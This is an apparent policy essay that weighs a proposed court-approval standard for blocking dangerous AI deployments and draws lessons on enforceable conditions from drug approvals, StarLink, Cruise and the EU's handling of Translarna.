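In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments "the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the test would be whether a model posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

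On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would set a higher standard for blocking a model, requiring the government to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

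There is a good argument for requiring a judge's approval. Before allowing the June withdrawal, a judge would have asked what Amazon's jailbreak let people do that weaker models didn't, and Anthropic could have presented its comparison. The government would have needed evidence, not just a loss of trust. Such a rule would plainly benefit Anthropic, but it would also benefit any other developer on bad terms with the administration.

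The word "imminent" is harder to defend. Suppose officials believe a model has a 5% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within two years. On average that means 500 deaths, which most people would call a significant risk of catastrophe. But the attack may be many months away, if it ever happens, so a judge could reasonably refuse to call it imminent. By the time the government could prove that a particular group was about to use the model, it might be too late to block the model, and arresting the group would make more sense.

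The standard also resembles the strictest one in American free-speech law. Mark and Scher explain that the government can classify research, and so stop people from publishing it, only if publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They expect courts to apply a test that is easier for the government to meet when judging a system for approving AI models. If they are right, the bill would require more proof from the government than the Constitution does.

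Whatever the standard, the government would have to meet it with information that the developer mostly holds. Putting the burden of proof on the government is reasonable if officials can first examine the model and the usage records. Without that access, a developer could win by telling the government very little. Congress could let officials suspend a release for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, while they gather evidence for a judge. The *FRONTIER Act* has its own emergency power, so some members of Congress evidently see the need to act quickly.

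### What made conditions enforceable

Four features seem to separate the conditions that officials could enforce from those they couldn't.

| Case | Measurable terms | Access to records | Penalty short of withdrawal | Automatic deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval before the 2022 reform | Partly: a trial, often with a loose schedule | Yes, once the trial finished | Hardly any | No |
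| StarLink | Yes, but nobody measured | No | Hardly any | No |
| Cruise | Yes, for crash reports | Yes, on request | Yes | For crash reports |
| Fable 5 after 30 June 2026 | Mostly no | Unclear | None in the letter | No |
| The EU's powers over AI models | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Measurable conditions did little good on their own. StarLink's condition was precise, but for two years nobody with a duty to enforce it tested the food. Cruise's breach came to light because a second agency knew about the dragging and the DMV could then demand the video. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be usage logs that the company can't edit and that officials can request without first proving a breach.

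Officials are more willing to impose a smaller penalty, but it still has to be larger than the gain from the breach. The $2.1 million in fines would not have deterred General Motors. State laws that make developers follow their own published frameworks also carry penalties that a large company can easily pay. A temporary limit on a model's users or abilities might work better than a small fine or a complete ban, because the developer would lose money every day until it complied.

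An automatic deadline matters most when the breach is a failure to act. Officials had an obvious moment to react when Cruise's car crashed, but a drug trial can get later every month without any event that forces a decision. If midodrine's approval had been set to expire in 2001 unless the companies produced a trial, they would have had to act before so many patients relied on the drug.

The evidence for this last feature is the weakest, because it comes mainly from what went wrong when there was no deadline. The cases also differ in so many other ways that nobody can say how much each feature contributed.

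### A medicine with all four features

The EU's conditional authorisation of the drug Translarna provides a test of the list, because it had all four features. The EU granted it in 2014 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Conditional authorisations expire after one year unless the European Commission renews them. The maker, PTC Therapeutics, had to carry out a specific trial for regulators, regulators could see the results, and EU law allowed fines for companies that neglected such obligations.

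The trial missed its main goal in 2015. Regulators asked for another, and the Commission kept renewing the authorisation. In 2022 the second trial also missed its main goal. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewal in September 2023, but patients' families campaigned to keep the medicine, and the Commission asked the experts to reconsider. The authorisation ended in March 2025.

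PTC kept its promise to run the trials that regulators asked for. The authorisation came up for renewal every year, but renewal had become the normal outcome. Nobody had decided in advance which trial result would end the authorisation, so each disappointing result led to a new argument about what it meant, and families who depended on Translarna were on one side of that argument.

The regulators had some reason to be patient, because the boys had few alternatives and some groups of patients in the first trial seemed to do better on the medicine. A rule that ended the authorisation automatically in 2015 might have taken away a useful treatment. But the regulators could have decided in 2014, when few patients depended on Translarna, how much uncertainty they would accept and for how long.

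So the list needs a fifth item, an agreement before release on what will happen after a bad result. For an AI model, officials could specify that if testers find a universal jailbreak in under two hours, the developer must restrict the model to approved customers within three days and keep it restricted until the repair passes a new test. This rule would sometimes restrict a model over a jailbreak that turned out to be harmless. Officials could allow exceptions for such cases if they had to publish their reasons each time, because developers will stop preparing for the deadline if exceptions become routine.
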